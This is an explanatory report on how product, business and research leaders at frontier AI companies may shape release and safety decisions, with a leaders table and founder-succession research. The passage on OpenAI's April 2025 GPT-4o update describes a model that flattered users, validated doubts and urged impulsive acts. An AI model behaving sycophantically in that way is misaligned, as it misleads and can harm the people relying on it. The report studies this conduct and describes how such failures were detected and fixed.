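# Product and business leaders at AI companies, and whether a leader's background affects safety decisions

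## The jobs in an AI company and how they differ

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. Some of their leaders spent their earlier careers as scientists, while others founded start-ups, managed products or ran businesses. Some people argue that a leader who came up through product or sales will treat a warning about a dangerous model differently from one who came up through a laboratory. In this debate, "safety" covers both harm that people do with a model, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon, and harm from the model's own behaviour.

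The work at an AI company divides roughly into five jobs. Researchers look for ways to make models more capable or better behaved. Engineers build and run the systems that train models and serve them to users. Product managers decide what the company builds for its users and when to release it, usually without managing the engineers who build it. Safety testers look for ways a model could do serious harm. Executives divide money, staff and computing power among these groups and answer to a board of directors.

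Most of the public evidence on these jobs comes from recruitment pages, which describe the duties of a post well but are a poor guide to who wins an argument inside the company. The titles also overlap. OpenAI advertises a single post for a "Research Engineer / Research Scientist", and many of Anthropic's safety testers are engineers by trade.

### One model from idea to use

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks. It is a company's account of its own mistake, and it concerns an update rather than a wholly new model, but it covers the whole process from idea to withdrawal.

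The update began as a set of candidate changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Some ideas like these come from researchers. OpenAI expects each researcher on the team that does the last research before release to own a research agenda and build the evaluations that track improvement, according to its job listing *Research Engineer / Research Scientist- Personal AGI (Post Training)*. Other ideas come from product managers. OpenAI's *Product Manager, Core Models* describes their task as translating what users need into requirements for the model and priorities for research. Anthropic's *Product Management, Research* (2026) describes a broader job, in which the product manager will "own the ideation and deployment of new models and products". Anthropic wants candidates who have already launched products that reached many people or made money.

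Some safety work starts before there is a model to test. In its job listing *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, OpenAI seeks someone to forecast severe risks, from biological misuse to a loss of human control over AI systems, and to explain to colleagues why costly safeguards are necessary. Engineers plan computing capacity, and executives decide how much each project gets. When OpenAI (2025) announced a new head of applications, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he would still directly oversee research, computing and applications, and would work with the board on the company's non-profit arm. The head of applications has since left, and by August 2026 the company's president was running daily operations, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*.

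Researchers then train the model, starting from a base model that has already learned from a very large body of text. They first tune it on examples of ideal answers. Next they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the training system rates each answer on several "reward signals", and the model shifts towards answers that rate highly. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

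The April update added a signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave no formula, but a simple one shows how adding a signal can weaken the others. Let the total reward be R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is a rating and each w is its weight. Suppose the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and all the others together have 0.2. Adding a new signal with a weight of 0.6 cuts the main signal's share of the total from 80% to 50%, even though its own weight hasn't changed. OpenAI believes that its changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal in a similar way, and that this signal had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the shift worse.

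While researchers adjust the training, engineers keep the processors and networks running, and product managers turn complaints and usage data into new tests and training examples. Safety staff can also begin measuring unsafe behaviour at this stage. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes a team that builds evaluations to show how and when such behaviour emerges during training. Executives have already set the budget and have little to do with the detail.

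OpenAI put finished candidates through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations run the model through fixed sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation.
- Experienced staff talk to the model at length, a practice the company informally calls "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations mostly measure whether a malicious user could get direct harm out of the model, and also cover its answers on subjects such as suicide. For the most capable models, staff test for severe risks such as help with bioweapons, and people inside and outside the company try to break the safeguards, which is known as red teaming.
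- An A/B test gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one.

At OpenAI, a bad result on the main safety evaluations could block a launch. The company also tested for deception and hallucination (confident false statements), but used those results more to track progress.

Safety testers do their most specialised work at this point. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)*, a job listing from the period of Claude 4, covers testing under the Responsible Scaling Policy. This is Anthropic's safety framework, a set of published rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. The team builds automated systems that can run thousands of variants of a test to find out whether a model has crossed a critical threshold in cybersecurity, biological and chemical research, or self-replication.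 Anthropic uses the team's reports in its release decisions. It asks applicants for a "hacker mindset" and does not require previous AI research.

By launch time, the evidence on the April update conflicted. The offline evaluations looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but several worried more about its tone and style, and none had been explicitly asked to look for sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Testers' impressions are hard to weigh against metrics, and Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, described how testers can end up trying to convince themselves that a model is good or bad. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The company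 wrote "we" throughout and did not name anyone who made the decision.

A launch takes a lot of coordination. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* tracks risks, safeguards, monitoring plans and decision points from early planning until after release. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Launches* covers the wider effort. The role involves helping teams trade off speed, quality and scope, and requires "the ability to influence without authority". Product managers also work mostly by persuasion. Engineers put the model into service, using the kind of rollout and recovery tools that OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Model Deployment- ChatGPT Engineering* lists among its duties. Executives decide what the others cannot settle, although who can formally approve a release differs between companies.

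OpenAI began the rollout on a Thursday and finished it the next day. Staff watched early usage over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before any conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence for them was only an impression and the user trial looked good.

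Testing continues as long as people use a model. Anthropic's *Staff Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* looks for weaknesses in products already in use before malicious users find them.

### What each job measures and fears

The companies don't publish time horizons for these jobs, so the ones below are estimates based on each job's duties. The entries describe how a job usually influences the person who holds it, though individuals vary.

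| Job | Usual measure of success | Usual time horizon | Error it teaches people to fear | What it sees best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Better results on evaluations; new methods that work | Months to years | Believing in an improvement that is not real | Why a model behaves as it does, and what the next one may be able to do |
| Engineer | Reliable, fast and affordable service | Minutes in an emergency, months for new capacity | An outage, or a change that nobody can reverse | How the system behaves under real use |
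| Product manager | Use, retention and sales | Weeks to a few quarters | Building something nobody wants, or shipping it too late | What users do, ask for and give up on |
| Safety tester | Dangers found and reduced before release | Weeks before a launch, years for forecasts | Passing a model that goes on to do severe harm | What a hostile user could get out of the model |
| Executive | Revenue, growth and progress on the company's mission | Half a year to several years | Running out of money, losing to a rival, or a public disaster | The competing claims on the whole company |

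The engineer's goals are the most exact. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Reliability* job includes setting "service level objectives", which are numerical targets for a system's reliability, and taking turns on call for emergencies. Consumer product work has less exact goals. In its advertisement for a head of consumer product, Anthropic looks for someone who ships products that people love and recommend to friends, and who cares about keeping users.

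A safety tester may therefore welcome a two-week delay because it could uncover a danger, while a product manager may object because users would have a worse product in the meantime and a rival could get ahead. The harm from a delay is also easier to see than the benefit, because lost sales appear in the accounts but nobody observes a disaster that a test prevented.

Executives can change how everyone else's work is measured. In early December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that revenue would be the company's most important business measure as it prepared to go public. He also wanted most projects to look only about six months ahead, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Yildirim's *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (2026). Yildirim inferred that safety was not the company's key priority for the coming months. That inference seems too strong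 given the fuller quotation in 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report. Brockman also told staff to resist pressures that get in the way of the company's mission, and said that some long-term investments would continue, such as using AI to develop drugs. Still, he tied efficiency to freeing more computing power for work that earns revenue, and research and safety testing need computing power too.

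### What a release decision includes

A release decision is the choice of whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make a model available. People can have very different kinds of access to the same model. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, set out the options as a grid of possible users and kinds of access. The users are governments and their AI safety institutes, trusted auditors, the research community and the general public. A chat window gives the least access. A programming interface lets outsiders build the model into their own software, and a fine-tuning interface lets them train it further. Downloadable weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, give them the model itself.

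A model safe enough in one square of the grid may be dangerous in another, since further training can remove its safeguards. Kembery and Reed also warned that the most profitable kind of access may help malicious users. In their view, too much caution can slow outside safety research and keep useful applications from the public.

Choosing a model's safeguards is separate from choosing its audience. OpenAI's head of preparedness sets risk thresholds and determines when a model needs extra protections or restrictions on its use, according to a company listing described by SiliconANGLE (2025). Companies can also release a model gradually. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Anthropic wants staff to define the question for an early-access trial before it opens and to set goals for launch readiness in advance.

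The last part is withdrawal. OpenAI could withdraw its April update in about a day because the model ran on computers it controlled. No company can recall weights that other people have downloaded, so Kembery and Reed urged special caution about releasing them. They wanted companies to commit in advance to the conditions for granting and revoking each kind of access, and in 2024 they judged most existing practice "ad hoc, opaque" and short of evidence. Two leaders who both approve a model can still make very different safety decisions if one opens it to a few vetted testers and the other posts the weights online.

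### Background, role and incentive

Take an invented engineer, Ruth, who has spent twelve years keeping large computer systems running. Her company promotes her to head of sales.

Her background is her training and her main work before her current job, so the promotion does not change it. She still knows how systems fail, and she may still ask how to undo a change before she agrees to make it.

Her duties and powers have changed completely. She now negotiates contracts and sets sales targets, and she can no longer halt a rollout herself.

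Her incentives are the rewards and penalties that follow from her choices, including pay, promotion and reputation. Many of these are new. Anthropic, for example, says on its job pages that advertised pay for sales jobs includes target commissions or bonuses. Other incentives may stay the same, since a company can give equity to staff in every job. OpenAI offers it to its threat modeller, researchers and product managers.

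If Ruth now presses for a launch before the safety tests are finished, her commission explains this much better than her years in engineering do. If she instead delays a profitable launch because the plan for withdrawing the model looks weak, her engineering background seems a more likely influence. But a failed launch would also lose her customers, so her commission might still be the reason.

Labels for leaders can hide this problem because they sound like job titles but describe a person's past. A research leader spent their earlier career mainly on scientific research, while an engineering leader mainly built and ran technical systems. A product leader mainly decided what to build for users and when to launch it. A business leader mainly founded, financed, sold for or managed companies. All four may now hold the same post and face the same pressures from the board and rivals. A fair test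 of background would compare leaders with matching roles and incentives but different pasts. Such matches are hard to find because there are only a handful of frontier AI companies.

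## Who leads the main AI companies

Sam Altman at OpenAI fits the common picture of an AI company's leader as a start-up founder or product manager with scientists working under him, but Dario Amodei at Anthropic fits it poorly. Checking how well the picture holds across the field requires a rule for classifying leaders by background, because many of them have done two or three kinds of work.

### The coding rule

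Each leader gets one of the four labels (research, engineering, product or business) according to which kind of work took up the most years before the person's present post. Some careers need further rules:

- For a founder who has led the company from the start, the years stop counting at the founding. If the company did something else before it turned to AI, as Meta and SpaceX did, those earlier years count too.
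- If two kinds of work each lasted at least four years, the later one decides, because it is closer to the person's present habits and contacts.
- Founding a company counts as business work, unless the founder mainly did research or engineering there.

A doctorate or job title alone does not determine a person's label. A few people count as "other" because they worked mainly in law, policy, journalism or administration, which fit none of the four labels. The four-year threshold is arbitrary, and it decides one important case, Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind.

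### The leaders in December 2026

The table lists chief executives, heads of research and heads of product or commerce. Where a larger company owns the AI group, it lists the chiefs of both. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral are smaller, so it includes only their chief executives. It also includes only the chief executive of xAI, which has lost several of its founding researchers since 2025. A dagger (†) marks a name based on reports from before October 2026, so someone else may now hold the post.

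| Company | Post | Leader | Training and main earlier work | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive | Sam Altman | Left a computer science degree; founded a start-up, then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator | Business |
| OpenAI | Chief scientist | Jakub Pachocki† | Doctorate in computer science; research at OpenAI | Research |
| OpenAI | President, in charge of product | Greg Brockman | Left university; technology chief at the payments company Stripe | Engineering |
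| Anthropic | Chief executive | Dario Amodei | Doctorate in biophysics; AI research at Google and OpenAI | Research |
| Anthropic | Chief science officer | Jared Kaplan | Doctorate in physics; university professor | Research |
| Anthropic | Head of product | Ami Vora† | Product management at Facebook, WhatsApp and the online marketplace Faire | Product |
| Google | Chief executive of the parent | Sundar Pichai† | Degrees in engineering and business; product management at Google | Product |
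| Google DeepMind | Chief executive | Demis Hassabis† | Ran a games studio; doctorate and research in neuroscience | Research |
| Google DeepMind | Technology chief | Koray Kavukcuoglu† | Doctorate in machine learning; research at DeepMind | Research |
| Google | Head of the Gemini app | Josh Woodward† | Product management at Google | Product |
| Meta | Chief executive of the parent | Mark Zuckerberg | Left university; founded and ran Facebook | Business |
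| Meta | Chief AI officer | Alexandr Wang | Left university; co-founded and ran Scale AI, which supplies training data | Business |
| Meta | Chief scientist for AI | Shengjia Zhao† | Doctorate in computer science; research at OpenAI | Research |
| Meta | Head of AI products | Nat Friedman† | Founded software companies; ran the code-hosting site GitHub | Business |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Chief executive | Elon Musk | Degrees in physics and economics; founded and ran several companies | Business |
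| Microsoft | Chief executive of the parent | Satya Nadella | Degrees in engineering, computing and business; ran engineering and cloud divisions | Engineering |
| Microsoft | Head of Microsoft AI | Mustafa Suleyman† | Left university; co-founded DeepMind and Inflection AI | Business |
| Microsoft | Chief scientist for AI | Karén Simonyan† | Doctorate in computer vision; research at DeepMind | Research |
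| Microsoft | Head of the commercial business | Judson Althoff† | Sales management at Oracle and Microsoft | Business |
| DeepSeek | Chief executive | Liang Wenfeng† | Engineering degrees; co-founded a hedge fund | Business |
| Moonshot | Chief executive | Yang Zhilin† | Doctorate in computer science; language-model research | Research |
| Mistral | Chief executive | Arthur Mensch† | Doctorate in machine learning; research at DeepMind | Research |

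After his doctorate, Amodei applied machine learning to biomedical data at Stanford, worked at Google Brain, and then helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as OpenAI's vice president of research, according to ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026).

His six co-founders have more varied backgrounds than Anthropic's reputation as a company of scientists suggests. The founding team includes three scientists with doctorates and a former journalist, according to the Swiss magazine Bilanz's *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026). The other two scientists are Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who has a doctorate in theoretical physics and led research at OpenAI, according to NeuronFeed's directory entry *Sam McCandlish*. Jack Clark, the former journalist, heads policy, and Chris Olah leads research on how models work internally.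 Tom Brown was the lead engineer on GPT-3. Daniela Amodei is the company's president, so NeuronFeed's *Tom Brown* is wrong to call all seven founders senior researchers.

Anthropic's seven founders all count among its top leaders because they hold power together. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust elects most of the board.

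Outside its founding group, Anthropic has hired people from product, engineering and finance. In January 2026, it announced that Vora would lead its product organisation after Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, moved to a team that builds experimental products. Vora works closely with the technology chief, Rahul Patil, who spent over 20 years building infrastructure at companies such as Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Stripe. The finance chief, Krishna Rao, joined from an online seller of sports merchandise (Anthropic, 2024).

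OpenAI's leadership has changed much more during 2026. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, stepped down in July for health reasons. Brockman, finance chief Sarah Friar and strategy chief Jason Kwon took over her duties, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). In August, Brockman told revenue chief Denise Dresser, who had once run the messaging company Slack, that her time at OpenAI was ending. She had been there for eight months, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*.

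Counting job titles can also overstate a leader's influence, and may do so for Friar. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) reported in July that she had lost influence over important financial decisions and that colleagues had left her out of some key meetings.

Meta's head of frontier AI is not a scientist either. Zuckerberg chose Wang in 2025 to lead Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds the company's most advanced models. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes an interview in which Zuckerberg praised Wang as an entrepreneur and said he had needed someone who could recruit the best researchers. Wang's old company worked closely with AI laboratories, so he knew their business well, but his job there was to run the company.

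### Hard cases

Hassabis is the hardest person to classify. He helped design the game *Theme Park* as a teenager, and after university he spent about eight years in the games industry, mostly running his own studio. He then earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and published research on memory and imagination before co-founding DeepMind in 2010. He would be a business leader by years alone, but he counts as a research leader under the four-year rule because his scientific career came second and lasted about five years.

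Hassabis's work since then supports labeling him a researcher, though it doesn't count under the rule. DeepMind spent its first years as a research laboratory with few products, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts protein structures. Still, someone who thinks people's first careers shape them most could reasonably call him an entrepreneur.

Brockman runs ChatGPT's product business and had become OpenAI's second-in-command by July, according to a CNBC report relayed by PYMNTS, but his background is in engineering. He was technology chief at Stripe, a post that Patil also held before joining Anthropic, and he played an important part in building OpenAI's early infrastructure (Сизов, 2026, *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії*).

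Simo's background was very different. She moved from eBay to Facebook in 2011 and rose there after running its advertising business, 智东西 reported. Much of the same job therefore passed from a product leader to an engineering leader within a few months. A table made in March 2026 would have had a different label for OpenAI's head of product, and anyone comparing the company's decisions before and after the change has to allow for that.

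Altman's background makes him a business leader. He is clearly not a research leader, and "product leader" doesn't fit him well. He left Stanford to found Loopt, an app for sharing one's location with friends, and later ran Y Combinator, where he picked young companies, advised their founders and helped them raise money. ChatGPT, which may make him seem like a product leader, turned OpenAI into a consumer company only after he became chief executive.

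Altman also may not be the right person to count as OpenAI's leader, since Brockman runs daily operations. According to Сизов, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's apps and API, said that everyone ultimately reports to Brockman. He was probably partly joking, but the product and infrastructure teams do report to Brockman. If the leader is whoever runs the company from day to day, OpenAI counts as led by an engineer rather than a businessperson.

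Mira Murati no longer works at any company in the table, but she was OpenAI's chief technology officer when it released ChatGPT and GPT-4. She trained as a mechanical engineer, managed the development of a car at Tesla and then led product and engineering at a company that made hand-tracking devices. At OpenAI she first worked on applications and partnerships, then became chief technology officer in 2022. She left in 2024 and founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

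Murati counts as a product leader for her time as OpenAI's technology chief, since most of her earlier work was deciding what to build and getting it to users. Her classification is less clear at her present company, because her background now includes her six years at OpenAI, which mixed product work with managing engineers and researchers. "Product leader" still seems a slightly better label.

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has two engineering degrees and co-founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares and later paid for DeepSeek. He counts as a business leader because he built and ran an investment firm. One could also call him an engineering leader, because the firm was so technical and his name appears on DeepSeek's research papers.

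Liang's case also shows how broad the business label is. It covers him, Altman, Musk and Wang, although trading shares, funding start-ups, making rockets and selling training data have little in common. If years of launching consumer products make a leader impatient with safety testing, for example, that would hardly apply to a hedge fund manager, who never had to launch any.

Daniela Amodei fits none of the labels, so she counts as "other". She studied English literature, worked in global health and on a congressional campaign, and then joined Stripe as a recruiter and later managed risk programmes there. *Dispatch from Anthropic* (Cox, 2026) reports that she rose to vice president of safety and policy at OpenAI. She is not a researcher, but much of her earlier work was about preventing harm, so it would be a mistake to treat every non-researcher as a product or sales person.

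### Two counts

The first count includes one chief for each of the nine companies. The chief can be either the head of the AI company or division, such as Hassabis at Google DeepMind, or the chief executive of the parent company, such as Pichai at Google. The second count includes all 22 people in the table.

| Who counts | Research | Engineering | Product | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the AI company or division (9 people) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
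| Chief of the parent company, where there is one (9 people) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Everyone in the leaders' table (22 people) | 9 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

On the first version, scientists run four of the nine companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Moonshot and Mistral. Leaders from outside research are still a narrow majority, but there are too many exceptions for the common picture to hold as a general rule.

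If we count the heads of parent companies instead of the heads of their AI units, Pichai, a product leader, replaces Hassabis at Google. Nadella replaces Suleyman at Microsoft, but neither is a research leader. Zuckerberg replaces Wang at Meta, and both are classified the same way. Musk remains on the list because he heads both SpaceX and xAI.

Counting Pichai instead of Hassabis as Google's leader makes little difference across all nine companies but much more in smaller groups. Among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scientists lead two of the three companies if Hassabis counts, and one if Pichai does. Among the six American companies, switching to Pichai reduces the number of scientists from two to one, leaving only Dario Amodei. The right choice depends on which of Google's two chiefs can overrule the other when a model is ready for release.

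Coding the hard cases differently changes the number of scientists only a little. Relabelling Hassabis as an entrepreneur gives three scientists out of nine instead of four. Relabelling Liang and Musk as engineers, which is defensible because both have been closely involved in technical work, leaves the number of scientists unchanged but reduces the business leaders from five to three. "Most AI companies have a chief who is not a scientist" is therefore a safer claim than "most have a chief from product or business". Neither is very secure, because with so few companies a single change of chief can move the result by 11 percentage points.

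In the second count, product and business people make up half of the 22, but which posts they hold matters more than the total. All five heads of research in the table are research leaders. Of the five people in charge of products or commerce, four came from product or business and the fifth, Brockman, came from engineering.

Three posts per company cover only a small part of senior management, and a larger sample from OpenAI and Anthropic looks more technical. This sample has Anthropic's seven founders along with Patil, Vora and Rao, and six people from OpenAI: Altman, Brockman, Friar, Kwon, Pachocki and the research chief, Mark Chen. Of these 16 people, six are research leaders, three are engineering leaders, four come from product or business, and three are "other" (Daniela Amodei, Clark and Kwon, who is a lawyer). Anthropic's large founding group accounts for much of this result, and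 including whoever runs sales under Brockman would probably add another business leader.

The common picture is therefore mostly right about product and revenue leaders, but much less reliable about chief executives. Anthropic's chief executive is a scientist and OpenAI's is an investor, yet both companies have scientists in charge of research and have hired people from large consumer internet companies to run their products.

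## Why product and business people reach the top

Business leaders run five of the nine main AI companies or divisions, and people from product or business also hold most of the commercial posts. Five explanations could account for this:

1. Training a model costs billions of dollars, which favours leaders who can raise money.
2. Once a model has paying users, most of the staff and most of the problems are commercial.
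3. Researchers often prefer research, so companies give the management to someone else.
4. Investors and boards replace technical founders, or add managers beside them, as a company grows.
5. Founders stay in charge whatever their training, and some founders are businesspeople.

All five could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about which companies have business leaders and when those leaders arrive.

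### Raising money

An AI company has to pay for processors and data centres long before a new model earns anything. Witman reports that Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the figure for 2025. Even a very profitable company may want outside funding for this. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) cites a Financial Times report that Meta sought $29 billion from private investors in 2025, while it was earning more than $40 billion a quarter from advertising.

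By mid-2025, OpenAI and its partners intended to invest $500 billion in data centres. A leader who has persuaded investors before should have an advantage in raising money on this scale. Altman fits this explanation well, since he spent years at Y Combinator helping founders raise money.

Among the nine companies, business leaders are less common at those that depend on outside investors. If the need for money favoured business leaders, the reverse should be true. Scientists run three of the four companies that depend on outside investors (OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Mistral), but only one of the five that can draw on a parent company or a related business (Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division, Microsoft AI, xAI and DeepSeek). xAI raised a lot of outside money before it joined SpaceX, but even if it is moved to the first group, scientists run three of the five companies there and one of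 the four in the other group. This sample is too small to show that investors prefer scientists, but it gives no evidence that they insist on businesspeople.

The clearest counterexample is Anthropic, which raised $13 billion in a single round in September 2025 under Dario Amodei, a scientist. DeepMind is a weaker one. Hassabis persuaded private investors to back the company in its early years, but Google bought it in 2014 and has funded it since, so he has had only one owner to convince. He also had earlier business experience from running a games studio.

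The evidence therefore supports only a weaker version of the funding explanation. A frontier AI company needs a leader whom investors trust, but a research record can earn that trust too, especially when the company has little to sell yet except its researchers' skill. Scientists may still find it harder to raise money on average. Those who tried and failed don't run frontier AI companies, so a count of the nine leaves them out.

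### Serving paying users

Altman gave a different reason, the growth of OpenAI's business, when he created the post of chief executive of Applications. He had already divided some of the work in March 2025. According to OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), Mark Chen became chief research officer, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, took charge of business and day-to-day operations. Lightcap had worked with Altman for nine years, first at Y Combinator.

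Six weeks later, Altman told staff that Fidji Simo would run Applications. In the message, which OpenAI published, he wrote that the company had started as a research lab. It had since also become a product company with hundreds of millions of users and, more recently, begun building computing infrastructure. It would soon operate a very large non-profit too. He said each of these "could be its own large company", and he wanted another leader to "strengthen our execution".

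The new post brought together existing business and operational teams. Simo's task was to help what Altman called the "traditional" company functions grow, and her experience suited the job. She was running the grocery-delivery company Instacart, where she had replaced the founder as chief executive in 2021, and she had sat on OpenAI's board for a year. She would report to Altman, who planned to spend more of his time on research, computing and safety systems. The teams for all three kept reporting directly to him.

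Altman's main reason for hiring her is plausible, because OpenAI had gained a huge number of users in a short time. But he was unlikely to mention any unflattering reasons in a message welcoming a new colleague.

If commercial growth brings in business people, they should arrive after a product succeeds, and mostly in customer-facing jobs. OpenAI's hiring in 2026 partly fits this pattern. Of the five important hires Haranas (2026) picked out in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*, three came from marketing, sales or partnerships. The other two were Ruoming Pang, an AI researcher from Meta, and Peter Steinberger, the developer of a popular AI agent.

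What happened later to Simo's post fits this explanation less well. *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Brockman, an engineering leader, took over her product duties when she went on medical leave in April 2026. OpenAI did not plan to hire a replacement, according to the CNBC report relayed by PYMNTS. Simo's illness is not evidence for or against the explanation, but OpenAI's decision to leave the post empty suggests that a company can have hundreds of millions of users without needing a career product manager.

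Anthropic has also grown into a large business, but it kept a scientist as chief executive and hired product and finance chiefs from outside. Commercial growth seems to explain who gets the posts just below chief executive much better than who gets the top job.

### Leaving researchers to their research

Some researchers would rather work on models than manage budgets, contracts and staff. If companies give those duties to someone else, we would expect many to have a professional manager working alongside a chief scientist. Meta's AI division has had such a pair since July 2025, when Meta made Shengjia Zhao the division's chief scientist under Alexandr Wang. Zhao had been part of the team behind the original ChatGPT, according to *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025).

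However, Mark Zuckerberg hired Wang more to recruit researchers than to spare them from management. After Meta's Llama 4 models had a lukewarm reception in April 2025, Zuckerberg began asking people for advice, including Wang, who was then running Scale AI. Two days after they spoke, Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. He advised building a small team of exceptionally able people and being willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was already prepared to rebuild the team and wanted a recruiter.

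In June, Meta announced that it would pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hire Wang (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). On 30 June, Zuckerberg put Meta's AI research and products under Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Wang would lead with Nat Friedman. In a memo to staff, Zuckerberg called Wang "the most impressive founder of his generation" and named 11 researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Goldman pointed out that Wang was not a computer scientist and that Meta's many AI scientists might not welcome the choice.

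Zuckerberg told the story of the call and the memo in October 2026, the same week Meta released the first model from Wang's lab that it considered frontier-class. That success may have made the choice look wiser than it did at the time. But Zuckerberg had also praised Wang as a founder in the 2025 memo, and the Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge* similarly describes him as a "start-up founder rather than a veteran researcher". Zuckerberg believed Wang's intensity and his contacts at leading AI labs could help rebuild Meta's research.

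Wang's first year was mixed. He assembled about 100 researchers, and in April 2026 they released Muse Spark, Meta's most credible model yet. But Pang left for OpenAI after seven months, and the team had trouble building new software for training models. Some employees thought Wang exaggerated fairly modest progress. Russ Salakhutdinov, a computer scientist who had been Meta's vice-president of AI research, was more positive and said Wang "knows what he doesn't know" and listens.

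The appointment also took power away from Chris Cox, the chief product officer. Because Wang reported directly to Zuckerberg, Cox no longer oversaw generative AI, according to a repost of a Financial Times article, *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, now reported to Wang. In later discussions, Wang gave priority to improving the models, while some other executives cared more about releasing AI products quickly, people familiar with the talks told the Financial Times. Business leaders therefore do not always take the commercial side against the researchers.

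OpenAI fits this explanation badly. Altman, a business leader, handed over commercial work partly to concentrate more on research. Chen moved from research into management, and Altman praised how much Chen had developed as a leader. Mike Krieger's move at Anthropic suggests that researchers aren't the only people who like hands-on work. It is hard to know how often researchers refuse management jobs, because companies don't announce who turned a post down.

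### Replacing founders

Studies of start-ups give the best evidence that investors and boards bring in professional managers. *Venture Capital and the Professionalization of Start-Up Firms* (Hellmann and Puri, 2002) uses hand-collected data on about 170 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. Some had venture capital, which is money from specialist investors who take a share in a young company and often a seat on its board. The companies with venture capital were more likely to replace a founder with an outside chief executive, and they did so sooner. They also hired a head of marketing sooner. Some founders left after a conflict and others agreed to go. Venture capitalists may choose companies that would have hired managers anyway, so the investors might not have caused the whole difference.

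In *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003), Noam Wasserman, a business scholar then at Harvard, followed 202 internet companies to study when founders lose the top job. He used event-history analysis, which estimates how an event changes the chance that a founder who is still in charge will be replaced soon afterwards. That chance rose sharply after a company finished developing its product, and again after each round of funding. Wasserman called this a paradox because succeeding at the job made founders more likely to lose it.

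There are two likely reasons. Once the product is ready, the company has to sell it and manage a larger staff, which the founder may not know how to do. Each round of funding can also give investors more power over the board, which chooses the chief executive.

*When Founders are Replaced*, a talk by Wasserman (2012), reported that half of the founders it covered had lost the top job a little over four years after starting their companies, and 52% had lost it by the third round of funding. Boards initiated 73% of the replacements. *The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2011) described faster turnover at 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive after three years, and fewer than a quarter still led their company when it went public.

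Investors may have good financial reasons for this. *The throne vs. the kingdom* (Wasserman, 2015) found that, among 6,130 American start-ups, those still under their founders' control were worth less. But founder control may not have lowered their value, since founders of struggling companies may keep control because nobody offers enough money to take it away.

These studies are only indirect evidence about scientists, because they compare founders with the managers who replace them, and many founders are businesspeople themselves. Simo's appointment at Instacart, where she replaced a founder, fits the pattern, but at OpenAI she worked under one.

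### Founders who stay

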